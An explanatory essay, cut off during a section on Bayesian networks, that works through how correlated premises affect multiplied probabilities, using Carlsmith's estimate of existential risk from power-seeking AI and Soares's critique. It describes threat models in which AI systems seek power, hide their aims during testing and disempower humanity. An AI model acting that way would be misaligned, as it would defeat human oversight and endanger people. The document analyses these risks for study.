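# Multiplying the Premises of an AI Catastrophe Argument: Independence, Correlation and the Multiple-Stage Fallacy

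## How a catastrophe estimate is built from premises

People estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in one of two ways. Some make a direct estimate, assigning a single probability to the whole outcome. Others use decomposition, in which they divide the argument for the outcome into premises, give each premise a probability and combine these into an overall probability. The outcome is usually an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems.

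A leading example of decomposition is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5 per cent by 2070. Critics object that multiplying along a list of premises tends to make the estimate too low, an error that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Defenders reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem, and that a single overall guess hides how many things have to happen before a catastrophe does. Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about the probabilities people put into it.

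### Credences and the chain rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls a degree of belief. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The probabilities in the dispute over AI are credences because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency.

A card example from Orloff and Bloom's MIT course notes, *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, introduces the other terms. Two cards are drawn from a pack of 52 without putting the first one back. For someone who has not seen the first card, the probability that the second is a spade is 1/4, because 13 of the 52 cards are spades and each card is equally likely to turn up second. This is the unconditional probability. If the first card is a spade, 12 of the remaining 51 cards are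 spades, so the probability falls to 12/51, or about 23.5 per cent. This is a conditional probability, written P(second is a spade | first is a spade), with the bar read as "given".

If a player draws two cards from a deck without putting the first one back, the draws are dependent, because a spade on the first makes a spade on the second slightly less likely. If the player puts the first card back and reshuffles, the probability of a spade on the second draw is 1/4 whatever the first card was, and the draws are independent. Two claims are independent when learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged.

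The general definition of conditional probability, for any claims A and B where A has some chance of being true, is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the chain rule for two premises:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The probability of drawing two spades in a row without replacement is 13/52 × 12/51 = 1/17, or 5.9 per cent. A player who multiplied 1/4 by 1/4 would get 6.25 per cent. The multiplication is correct, but the second 1/4 is the unconditional probability of drawing a spade, and the calculation needs the conditional probability, which is lower because one spade has already been drawn.

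The rule extends to any number of premises:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. When each conditional probability is written as the fraction that defines it, the top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the next, leaving only the probability that all n premises are true. This proof doesn't assume independence, so the rule holds whether the premises are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent. If they are independent, each conditional probability equals the unconditional one, so the unconditional probabilities can be multiplied instead.

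Philosophers often use bets to argue that a person's degrees of belief, or credences, should follow the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. This person should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost $105 and return exactly $100, so the person loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is exposed to sure losses of this kind.

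The rules of probability are harder to follow when a credence is conditional. To find a credence in B given A, a person has to rule out every possibility in which A is false, scale up the remaining credences until they sum to 1, and then add up those for the possibilities in which B is true. With cards, this can be done by counting, but nobody can list all the possible futures of AI, so the person has to imagine a world in which A has come true and judge how likely B would be there.

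### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote about AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he called APS systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. That model can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but is not strategically aware, because it models only the game.

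The worry is that an APS system with faulty objectives would have a reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any objective, and to resist the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasted such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

Carlsmith's argument divides the route to catastrophe into six premises about what happens by 2070. The labels in the table come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique that takes Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of the argument. The last two columns are calculated from Carlsmith's credences.

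| Premise | In plain words | Credence, given all the premises above it | Running product | Chance that this is the first premise to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
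| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. He gave reasons for each number, some of them brief. The 65 per cent for Possibility was his own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' research, and he thought anything below 10 per cent "weirdly confident". For Incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful in many jobs, but gave a 20 per cent chance that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead.

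Carlsmith had the most trouble with the premise about alignment difficulty. He expected that a system safe on every possible input would be very hard to build, but the premise concerns only the inputs a system will actually meet. It compares how hard it is to build systems that behave well on those inputs with how hard it is to build systems that misbehave but that somebody would still want to deploy. Testing should expose many of the misbehaving systems, and developers have reason to fear liability and public backlash. A system could hide its aims during testing, but only if it had a fairly specific pattern of incentives, and Carlsmith was unsure how common that would be.

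For Power-seeking, he weighed the number of careless actors against the likelihood that earlier, smaller accidents would already have made people cautious. For Disempowerment, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. He admitted he had not thought very much about the 95 per cent estimate for Catastrophe.

Most of Carlsmith's optimism came from two premises. As the last column of the table shows, 66 of the 95 percentage points outside the catastrophe scenario drop out at Possibility or Alignment difficulty. Carlsmith invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own numbers, and the chain rule makes this easy. A reader who is now certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 can replace the 65 per cent with 100, and if the other five credences stay the same, the product rises to 7.9 per cent.

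### Conditional numbers, not independent ones

Carlsmith made the probability of every premise after Possibility conditional on all the premises before it, so he did not treat the six as independent. He marked this condition with a vertical bar followed by the numbers of the earlier premises. He also reasoned this way in his comments on Power-seeking, writing that the probability goes up a lot once one supposes that the incentives are strong and alignment is hard, because in that world people are probably building systems that are both misaligned and tempting.

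Carlsmith's appendix lets us calculate the size of one such adjustment. In a shorter version of the argument, which leaves out Incentives, he put Alignment difficulty at 35 per cent instead of 40. He gave strong incentives a probability of 80 per cent, given that APS systems are possible, so the 35 per cent must equal 0.8 × 40 per cent plus 0.2 × the probability he would give Alignment difficulty if incentives were weak. That probability is 15 per cent, so he thought Alignment difficulty more than twice as likely with strong incentives as without them. The gap may be too small, but it shows that he did not treat the two premises as independent.

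The conditioning matters most for Disempowerment. The 40 per cent is Carlsmith's credence that AI will disempower humanity by 2070, given that all the earlier premises are true, including that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His unconditional probability would be close to the running product of 5.4 per cent, with a little added for routes that skip a premise. Thorstad restates all six premises as unconditional claims and mentions the change in a footnote. This does no harm in his paper, because he assesses whether the arguments for the premises succeed and doesn't multiply any probabilities. But attaching Carlsmith's percentages to Thorstad's wording would badly misreport what Carlsmith believed.

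The product is the probability that all six premises are true. The probability of an AI catastrophe is higher, because one could also happen if a premise were false. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios of that sort. A product of 5 per cent does not imply that any particular premise is unlikely, and four of the six credences are above one half.

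In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report to say that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, a figure he repeated in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He wrote that his probabilities had shifted but gave only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises had moved. Raising the first five credences to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent would take the product from 5 to 10 per cent, and a person could make any one of those changes without feeling that they had changed their mind about much.

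### Carlsmith's own cautions

Carlsmith anticipated most of the later criticism. He called his numbers unstable and asked readers to treat them as very tentative. He gave them because people can't tell whether they disagree when they use a phrase like "significant risk". His central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used the highest values he found plausible for every premise, the product was about 40 per cent.

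He also listed three worries about assigning conditional probabilities to the premises of a long argument, and cited Yudkowsky on the multiple-stage fallacy. First, people may find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Second, the result may depend too much on the number of premises, since each extra premise lowers it if people avoid very high probabilities. Third, the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false. All three worries suggest that a product like his is too low.

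A long list of premises need not produce a low probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 blog post, works through eleven claims that would each undercut the case for catastrophe if true, and arrives at 42 per cent before averaging in the much lower estimates of skilled forecasters. For a product of eleven factors to be that high, the factors must average about 92 per cent. This arithmetic does not establish whether people are willing to assign probabilities that high when they should.

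Carlsmith also warned that compressing an argument into very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things the argument requires. He added that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and that some outcomes really do need many conditions to hold. He had two further doubts, both of which point towards a lower estimate. The whole story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and in his experience such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Also, the people he talked to most about the subject were already worried about it.

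Carlsmith's list of cautions therefore does not settle whether 5 per cent was too low or too high. That depends on how dependence between premises changes the product, and how large the effect can be. It also depends on whether people who suppose that the earlier premises are true can supply the conditional probabilities that the chain rule needs, or whether they write down something closer to the unconditional ones.

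## How dependence between premises changes the product

When two claims tend to be true together, the probability that both are true is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. When the truth of one makes the other less likely, it is lower. Statisticians call the difference the covariance of the two claims:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B).

Pati (2012), in *Properties of Expectation*, a set of university lecture notes, derives this by scoring each claim 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. He also rewrites the covariance in a form that is easier to interpret:

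Cov(A, B) = P(B) × [P(A | B) − P(A)].

The term in square brackets is how much the probability of A changes when someone learns that B is true. If it doesn't change, the covariance is zero, and multiplying the probabilities of A and B gives the correct joint probability.

Given that APS systems are possible, Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives at 80 per cent and of alignment difficulty at 35 per cent, which multiply to 28 per cent. But he put alignment difficulty given strong incentives at 40 per cent, so his probability for both was 32 per cent, and the covariance is 0.04. If he had ignored this dependence and used 35 per cent when multiplying his six premises, his final answer would have been 4.5 per cent instead of 5.1 per cent.

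An increase of four percentage points reflects fairly strong dependence for this pair. The joint probability cannot exceed the probability of the less likely claim, which is 35 per cent, and Carlsmith's 32 per cent is more than halfway from the independent value to that limit. When one premise is already likely, dependence can raise the product only slightly.

People who argue about these estimates usually speak of correlation, which is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The term can mislead because there is more than one way to rescale. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives an example of two events with probabilities of 29 and 22 per cent. If the events are independent, the probability that both occur is 6.4 per cent. If their correlation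 is 0.2, that probability is 10.1 per cent on one standard definition and 7.0 per cent on another. On the first definition, the probabilities of these two events limit their correlation to between −0.34 and 0.83. A conditional probability such as P(B | A) does not have this ambiguity, which is a good reason to state dependence in that form.

With three or more premises, the covariances of all the pairs don't determine the probability that every premise is true. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the three claims are that the first landed heads, that the second landed heads, and that exactly one of them landed heads. Each claim has probability 1/2 and any two are independent, so every covariance is zero and the product is 1/8, but the three claims can never all be true. If the third claim is instead that both coins landed the same way up, every pair is still independent, but the probability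 that all three claims are true is 1/4. The chain rule gives the right probability in both cases because its last factor is the probability of the third claim given the first two together, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### What separate probabilities leave open

Suppose a person gives an unconditional probability to each of n premises and says nothing about how they are related. Call these probabilities a₁ to aₙ. The probability that all the premises are true must then lie between two limits:

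max(0, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

The upper limit on the probability that all the premises are true is the smallest of their individual probabilities a₁, …, aₙ, since the premises cannot all be true more often than any one of them is. For the lower limit, premise i is false with probability 1 − aᵢ, and the probability that at least one premise is false is no greater than the sum of these. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower limit, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1), or zero if this is negative. According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole knew at least the two-event version in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that the limits cannot be tightened without information about the dependence.

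For some lists the limits are close together. If six premises each have a probability of 95 per cent, the probability that all are true is between 70 and 95 per cent, and it is 74 per cent if they are independent. Lists with lower percentages allow a much wider range. Carlsmith's six percentages, if applied to the unconditional wording that Thorstad uses, are compatible with any probability of catastrophe from 0 to 40 per cent. The lower limit is zero because the six probabilities add up to 3.85, which is less than 5, and the upper limit is 40 per cent because that is the smallest of the six.

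Both ends of that range are possible in principle. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment have 40 per cent each, so they could exclude each other, in which case the six premises could not all be true. The probability would reach 40 per cent only if those two premises were true in exactly the same circumstances and the other four were true whenever they were. The independent product of 5.1 per cent is one point in the range, and choosing it requires an argument for independence, just as choosing any other figure requires an argument for dependence.

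Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the range. If the truth of the earlier premises never makes a later one less likely, each factor in the chain rule is at least as large as that premise's unconditional probability. The product calculated under independence is then the lower limit, and the range is 5.1 to 40 per cent. The upper limit is still about eight times the lower, and only information about how strongly the premises depend on one another can reduce that gap further.

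Carlsmith's own estimate does not have this problem, because a full set of conditional probabilities gives exactly one product.

### A shared factor worked through

A simple model shows where the answer may fall between the limits. Let H be a hypothesis that bears on six premises, as an assumption about the pace of AI progress might. H has a probability of 0.5. Each premise has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. In each case the premises are independent, so for someone who knows whether H is true, learning that one premise is true doesn't change the probability of the others. This is called conditional independence, which *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) defines as ordinary independence with every probability conditional on a further event.

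Someone who does not know whether H is true should give each premise a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Multiplying six of these together gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent. To find the true joint probability, one multiplies within each case and then averages:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 0.5 × 0.5314 + 0.5 × 0.0007 = 26.6 per cent.

Assuming independence makes the product too low by a factor of 5.7, even though 0.6 is the correct unconditional probability for every premise. The error comes from using unconditional probabilities in the chain rule instead of conditional ones.

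The correct conditional probability of each premise depends on how likely H is once the earlier premises are true. A premise is three times as likely to be true with H as without it (0.9 against 0.3), so by Bayes' theorem each true premise triples the odds on H. The odds start at 1 to 1. After one true premise they are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, so the second premise has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. After two true premises the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, so the third premise has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The table shows the results through the sixth premise.

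| Premise | Odds on H, given that the earlier premises are true | Probability of H | Probability of this premise, given the earlier ones | Correct running product | Running product of 0.6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 3 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.75 | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Third | 9 to 1 | 0.900 | 0.84 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| Fourth | 27 to 1 | 0.964 | 0.88 | 33.2% | 13.0% |
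| Fifth | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| Sixth | 243 to 1 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 26.6% | 4.7% |

The chain rule gives the same 26.6 per cent as averaging over the two cases. The conditional probabilities rise quickly at first and then level off just below 0.9, because after three or four true premises H is almost certain and another true premise barely raises its probability. For the first two premises, the covariance is 0.45 − 0.36, or 0.09.

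Nearly all of the 26.6 per cent comes from the case in which H is true, and less than 0.05 percentage points comes from the case in which it is false. Ferson and colleagues describe the same effect in engineering, where a single fire or flood can disable several components. The risk that the whole system fails may then depend mainly on the risk of that one cause, which an analyst will miss by multiplying the failure rates of the separate components.

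The relative error from assuming independence grows with the number of premises. In this model the true joint probability is 1.25 times the independent product for two premises, 5.7 times for six and about 29 times for ten (17.4 per cent against 0.6). A simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gave larger ratios, with 14 advisers that were each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2 and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5. The ratios are so large partly because there are many advisers and partly because each error is fairly unlikely by itself.

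In the extreme case, a shared factor completely determines every outcome. Suppose all the jelly beans in a jar are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and nobody has looked inside. Each bean drawn has an unconditional probability of 1/3 of being blue. Multiplying these probabilities for 100 draws gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. But if the first bean is blue then they all are, so every factor after the first is 1 and the probability of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3. This is the upper limit, because a joint probability can't exceed the smallest of the unconditional probabilities.

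A second jar holds equal numbers of red, green and blue beans, and the person drawing puts each bean back and shakes the jar before drawing again. The probability of blue is again 1/3 on every draw, but this time 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ is the correct probability of drawing 100 blue beans in a row. Someone who knew only the probability of blue on each draw could not tell the two jars apart.

### Why one piece of evidence moves several numbers

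Suppose that someone in the six-premise model comes across evidence that is three times as likely if H is true as if H is false. The odds on H go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each premise then has an unconditional probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The joint probability becomes 0.75 × 0.9⁶ + 0.25 × 0.3⁶, or 39.9 per cent. Multiplying the six new unconditional probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.75⁶, or 17.8 per cent.

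Raising all six probabilities because of one finding, H, does not count that finding six times, since the probabilities are of different claims and H bears on each of them. Similarly, a doctor who gets a positive flu test should more strongly expect the patient to have a fever, a cough and aching muscles. Raising the probability of a fever but not of a cough would be inconsistent.

The factors in the chain rule do not all move by the same amount, however:

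| Premise | Conditional probability before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Fourth | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fifth | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Sixth | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The evidence supports H exactly as strongly as one true premise does, so each conditional probability rises to the value that the next one had before. The later ones hardly change because they already assume several true premises, which make H very likely. Adding 0.15 to every conditional probability, because each unconditional probability rose by 0.15, would give the last premise a probability of 1.05.

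Treating the premises as independent also distorts how the estimate changes after news about the shared factor. The true joint probability rises by half, from 26.6 to 39.9 per cent, while the independent product almost quadruples, from 4.7 to 17.8 per cent. A forecaster who multiplies unconditional probabilities will therefore report a risk that is too low and that changes too much, in proportion, after such news.

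Learning that a premise is true has a different effect from finding evidence about H. If we learn that the first premise is true, its factor rises from 0.60 to 1 and the other five stay the same, because they were already conditional on it. The joint probability rises to 44.3 per cent. For the same reason, a reader who has learned only that APS systems are possible can raise Carlsmith's first credence to 100 per cent and leave the others unchanged. A reader who became certain by watching particular systems at work has probably also learned something about how useful they are and how hard they are to control, and should reconsider the later credences too.

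Two pieces of evidence can also overlap. If a second finding is also three times as likely when H is true as when it is false, and is independent of the first once we know whether H is true, the probability of H rises to 0.9 and the joint probability to 47.8 per cent. If the second finding only repeats the first, the joint probability should stay at 39.9 per cent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, uses Wittgenstein's man who checks a doubtful newspaper story by buying another copy of the same paper to illustrate the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. The model has the same structure as the six-premise example, with indicators that are independent once the state of the thing they indicate is known. Its developers call this assumption unrealistic, since many indicators have a common cause, and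 say they adopted it partly to keep the calculations manageable.

The six-premise example simplifies in the same way. Real premises may share several factors and may remain dependent even after H is known. If they remain positively dependent within each case, 26.6 per cent is still too low.

### When the premises pull against each other

Dependence can also lower the product, as it does when two spades are drawn from a pack without replacement. Negative dependence often comes from a trade-off. Ferson and colleagues imagine two safety systems, one of which always responds first to a particular kind of trigger. If use wears the systems out and the triggers do not arrive at random, one may age while the other stays fresh. The two are then less likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest.

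A small change to the shared-factor model produces the same effect. Suppose premise A has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false, and these values are reversed for premise B. Each premise still has an unconditional probability of 0.6. But learning that A is true raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.75, which lowers the probability of B to 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that both are true is therefore 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, rather than the 0.36 that independence would give. The covariance is −0.09, compared with +0.09 when H makes both premises more likely.

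In a list of six, the result depends on how many premises run the other way:

| Premises that H makes less likely | True joint probability | Product of unconditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six | 26.6% | 4.7% |
| One | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| Two | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Three | 2.0% | 4.7% |

One contrary premise reduces the joint probability by about two-thirds but leaves it above the independent product. Two reduce it below the independent product. Showing that most of an argument's premises support one another therefore doesn't establish that the independent product is too low, because a minority of contrary premises can outweigh them.

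Carlsmith's argument may contain a link of this kind. He thought that serious accidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and even global bans on some systems, which would make it less likely that power-seeking ends in the disempowerment of humanity. He also thought that a world with a trillion dollars of such damage would be in a dire position, which would make disempowerment more likely. His estimate of 40 per cent for Disempowerment has to reflect both effects.

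### Correcting for correlation twice

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones as the first error. In the shared-factor model, using conditional probabilities changes the six factors from 0.60 each to 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90. This raises the product from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent and fully accounts for the dependence between the premises.

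The 26.6 per cent already accounts for the correlation between the premises, which is why the second factor is 0.75 and not 0.60. Someone who knows that positive correlation raises a joint probability can easily make the mistake of raising the figure again. Multiplying it by the same factor of 5.7 a second time would give 152 per cent, which is impossible. Adding the original correction of 21.9 percentage points again would give about 49 per cent, which is just as wrong but harder to notice because it lies below the upper limit of 60 per cent.

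Anyone who objects that Carlsmith's 5 per cent must be too low because his premises are correlated makes this mistake if his conditional probabilities are right. His 65 per cent for Power-seeking, for example, already includes the increase for strong incentives and difficult alignment. The 40 per cent upper limit does not leave room for a correction either, because it treats his 40 per cent for Disempowerment as unconditional. His unconditional figure would be only a little above 5.4 per cent. The probability that all six premises are true cannot exceed the probability of Disempowerment, so on his own credences the upper limit is close to the 5.1 per cent he calculated.

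The conditional probabilities may be wrong. A person can write "given the earlier premises" next to a number without having seriously supposed those premises when estimating it. A forecaster who updates only halfway makes an error, and the right fix is to complete the update in the factors where it fell short.

Taking the premises in a different order is one way to check whether someone's estimates account for dependence, since P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(B) × P(A | B). Given that APS systems are possible, Carlsmith's credences put strong incentives and alignment difficulty together at 32 per cent, and alignment difficulty alone at 35 per cent. To be consistent, he should give strong incentives a probability of 32/35, or about 91 per cent, if alignment is difficult. Someone who accepts his other numbers but still answers 80 per cent has ignored the dependence in that direction. The check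 cannot show which of the two answers needs to change, and consistent numbers can still be badly judged.

A critic who thinks the product is too low therefore has to say which conditional probability is too low and why. For example, the critic might argue that if incentives are strong and alignment is hard, the probability of damaging power-seeking is 80 per cent, not Carlsmith's 65. With his other five credences unchanged, the product would rise from 5.1 to 6.3 per cent.

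## What links the premises about AI, and how models represent it

Premises can depend on one another causally or evidentially. In a causal link, the truth of one premise helps make another true, as when strong incentives to build APS systems lead more people to build them. In an evidential link, neither premise affects the other, but both depend on a fact or theory that we are unsure of. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low air pressure causes both.

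### Links among Carlsmith's premises

The Incentives and Alignment difficulty premises are causally linked. Carlsmith expected that without strong incentives, fewer unsafe systems would be attractive enough to deploy, which would make the alignment premise less likely to be true.

Fast growth in AI capability would make both Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment more likely. Carlsmith did not assume fast growth, but he described its effects. He expected weaker systems to misbehave in ways that people would notice and correct, and called these episodes warning shots. If much stronger systems follow within months, researchers have little time to learn from the warning shots, so alignment is more likely to remain hard. Governments and companies also have less time to correct a system that has started to seek power, and a developer or AI system a few months ahead of its rivals has a larger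 advantage. Someone who learns that alignment is hard should therefore become more confident that growth is fast, and so more confident of disempowerment.

Weak institutions make both Power-seeking and Disempowerment more likely. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, expected incompetence at both stages. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), a review with replies by Carlsmith, he imagined developers who find an AI system drawing up plans to kill everyone and simply retrain it until the plans no longer appear. He expected the response to an accident to be little better, and bet that even Covid-19, which had cost about $10 trillion, would not lead governments to stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

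Carlsmith was less pessimistic, and pointed out that some apparent incompetence reduces the risk. The public may be unduly suspicious of a new technology, as it has been of nuclear power and cloning, and may push regulators to act. The premises about reckless deployment and failed correction still tend to be true or false together, because both are more likely to be true in a careless society than in an over-cautious one.

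A trillion-dollar failure could also make full disempowerment less likely, by prompting a strong response. Carlsmith described a scenario in which an AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a bioweapon before anyone can stop it. He could readily imagine research bans afterwards, and nations threatening to bomb one another's largest computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but thought it unlikely to happen, because few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this, and said he was thinking of revising his probability for Disempowerment to reflect a stronger correlation with trillion-dollar damage.

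Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any failure on that scale, so such a failure would also mean that people had not responded to them adequately. People who responded poorly to the warnings may also mishandle the disaster.

An invented example shows how the causal and evidential effects combine. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak, and the chance of a trillion-dollar failure is 20 per cent if they are strong and 80 per cent if they are weak. Without a response to the failure, the chance of disempowerment would be 30 per cent with strong institutions and 70 per cent with weak ones. The response cuts these chances to 10 and 60 per cent.

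| What the forecaster takes into account | Probability of disempowerment, given the damage |
|---|---|
| Neither effect | 50% |
| Only the response to the damage | 35% |
| Only what the damage reveals about institutions | 62% |
| Both effects | 50% |

The damage raises the probability of weak institutions from 50 to 80 per cent, which in this example exactly offsets the benefit of the response. With other numbers, either effect could be larger. A forecaster who thinks only about how people would react to a disaster will underestimate the conditional probability.

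### Soares and Carlsmith on what ties the premises together

Soares's main complaint was about dependence among all the premises. He gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent for a three-premise version of the argument, for a product of 77 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's result of about 5 per cent. He suspected that Carlsmith's method accounted for part of the gap. He argued that if one or two surprising premises have already come true, some "underlying force" probably connects all of them, and the probabilities of the later ones should rise steeply.

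He also argued that if the first stages on a list happen as predicted, we should trust the rest of the list more. The future could have gone many other ways, so the reasoning behind the list was probably at least partly right.

Carlsmith agreed, and gave an extreme example of his own. Suppose someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. These events are unrelated, so it would be right to treat them as nearly independent. But if you do win the lottery as predicted, you should start to wonder whether the person has some uncanny foresight, and take the other predictions more seriously.

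Carlsmith suggested that the stages of the AI argument might be connected by a fast take-off that leaves one group far ahead, by general civilisational incompetence, or by "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning Yudkowsky. But how easy alignment is in absolute terms seemed to him "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with when advanced AI arrives or how well civilisation responds. His best candidate for connecting those pairs was the evidential one, that Yudkowsky is right in general.

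The reservation is weaker than it looks, because the premise in Carlsmith's argument is about how hard alignment will be for the people who build APS systems, with the knowledge they have by then, rather than how hard it is in absolute terms. Carlsmith wrote that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind came after 2070. Timing therefore has a causal effect on whether the premise is true, even if it has none on the underlying technical problem.

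Even if two premises have no causal link, one can be evidence for the other, and a reader's credences should reflect that. The chain rule uses the probability of one premise given another, whether or not either affects the other. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Yudkowsky's general view of AI is right. If it is right, the reader gives a 90 per cent chance to advanced AI arriving soon and 90 per cent to alignment being hard. If it is wrong, the figures are 50 and 30 per cent. Before learning when advanced AI arrives, the reader should give hard alignment a probability of 48 per cent. On learning that it has arrived soon, the reader should become more confident in Yudkowsky's view and raise that probability to 56 per cent, even if the arrival date has no effect on how hard alignment is.

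The size of this increase depends on how distinctive the successful prediction was. If the reader would also have given early arrival a 90 per cent probability assuming Yudkowsky is wrong, the arrival is no evidence for his view, and the probability of hard alignment stays at 48 per cent. Many people who reject Yudkowsky's conclusions have expected powerful AI, so its arrival alone should do little to change their minds. A successful prediction that his critics had rejected would be stronger evidence.

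The difference between causal and evidential links matters to someone deciding what to do. Slowing AI development would give researchers more time, which might make alignment less of a problem. But if early arrival and hard alignment were linked only because Yudkowsky had predicted both, delaying AI's arrival would not make alignment easier.

Carlsmith's explanation of his disagreement with Soares also raises the question of dependence. He said he put more weight than Soares on favourable answers to many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how fast take-off will be, how competent civilisation is and whether people can correct mistakes. He therefore had substantial doubts about many premises to which Soares gave a probability above 90 per cent, and the doubts added up. This is reasonable if the doubts are separate, but his list also included the possibility that some crucial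 part of the discussion is confused. Such a confusion could undermine several premises at once. If it accounts for most of his doubts, multiplying the premises' probabilities as though they were independent counts the same doubt several times.

Carlsmith's remedy was to make any shared factor a separate premise. He sketched a two-step argument: advanced AI arrives by 2070, and the people at Soares's institute who then expect catastrophe are right. This captures the evidential link, but it depends almost entirely on one judgement about a group of people and omits the chance of catastrophe if they are wrong. Carlsmith hoped to work on versions that would specify the likely shared factors and still allow for catastrophe without them.

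### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network does this with a diagram and a set of tables. To build one for an argument like Carlsmith's, a modeller would take four steps:

1. Write down each premise and each shared factor, such as fast capability growth, as a separate node.
2. Draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. The arrows must never lead back to where they started.
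3. Give each node a table with its probability for every combination of answers at the nodes that point to it.
4. Find the probability of any complete scenario by multiplying one entry from each table, then add up the scenarios in which the outcome occurs.

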